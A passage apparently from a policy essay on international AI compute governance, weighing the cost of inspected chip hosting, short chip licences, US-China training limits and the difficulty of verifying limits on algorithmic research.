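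Inspected hosting would cost more, because the payer has to outbid developers looking for a haven. If those developers offer $50 million a year, as in the earlier example, and inspectors would notice a breach within three months, a payment of $53 million is enough. Chips with short operating licences would suit this agreement well, since the ruler needs working chips to earn anything from his data centres.

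Limits on AI training in China or the United States would hold only if both countries accepted limits, inspections were fast, and both sides believed that racing is dangerous. A payment could then compensate a chipmaker or fund inspectors, but it could not replace these conditions.

Limits on research into better algorithms would be the hardest to buy. Researchers can test many ideas on a few permitted chips, and a discovery may fit in a short document. The payer could spend billions of dollars without learning whether the ruler had kept his promise, and an honest ruler would struggle to prove that he had.
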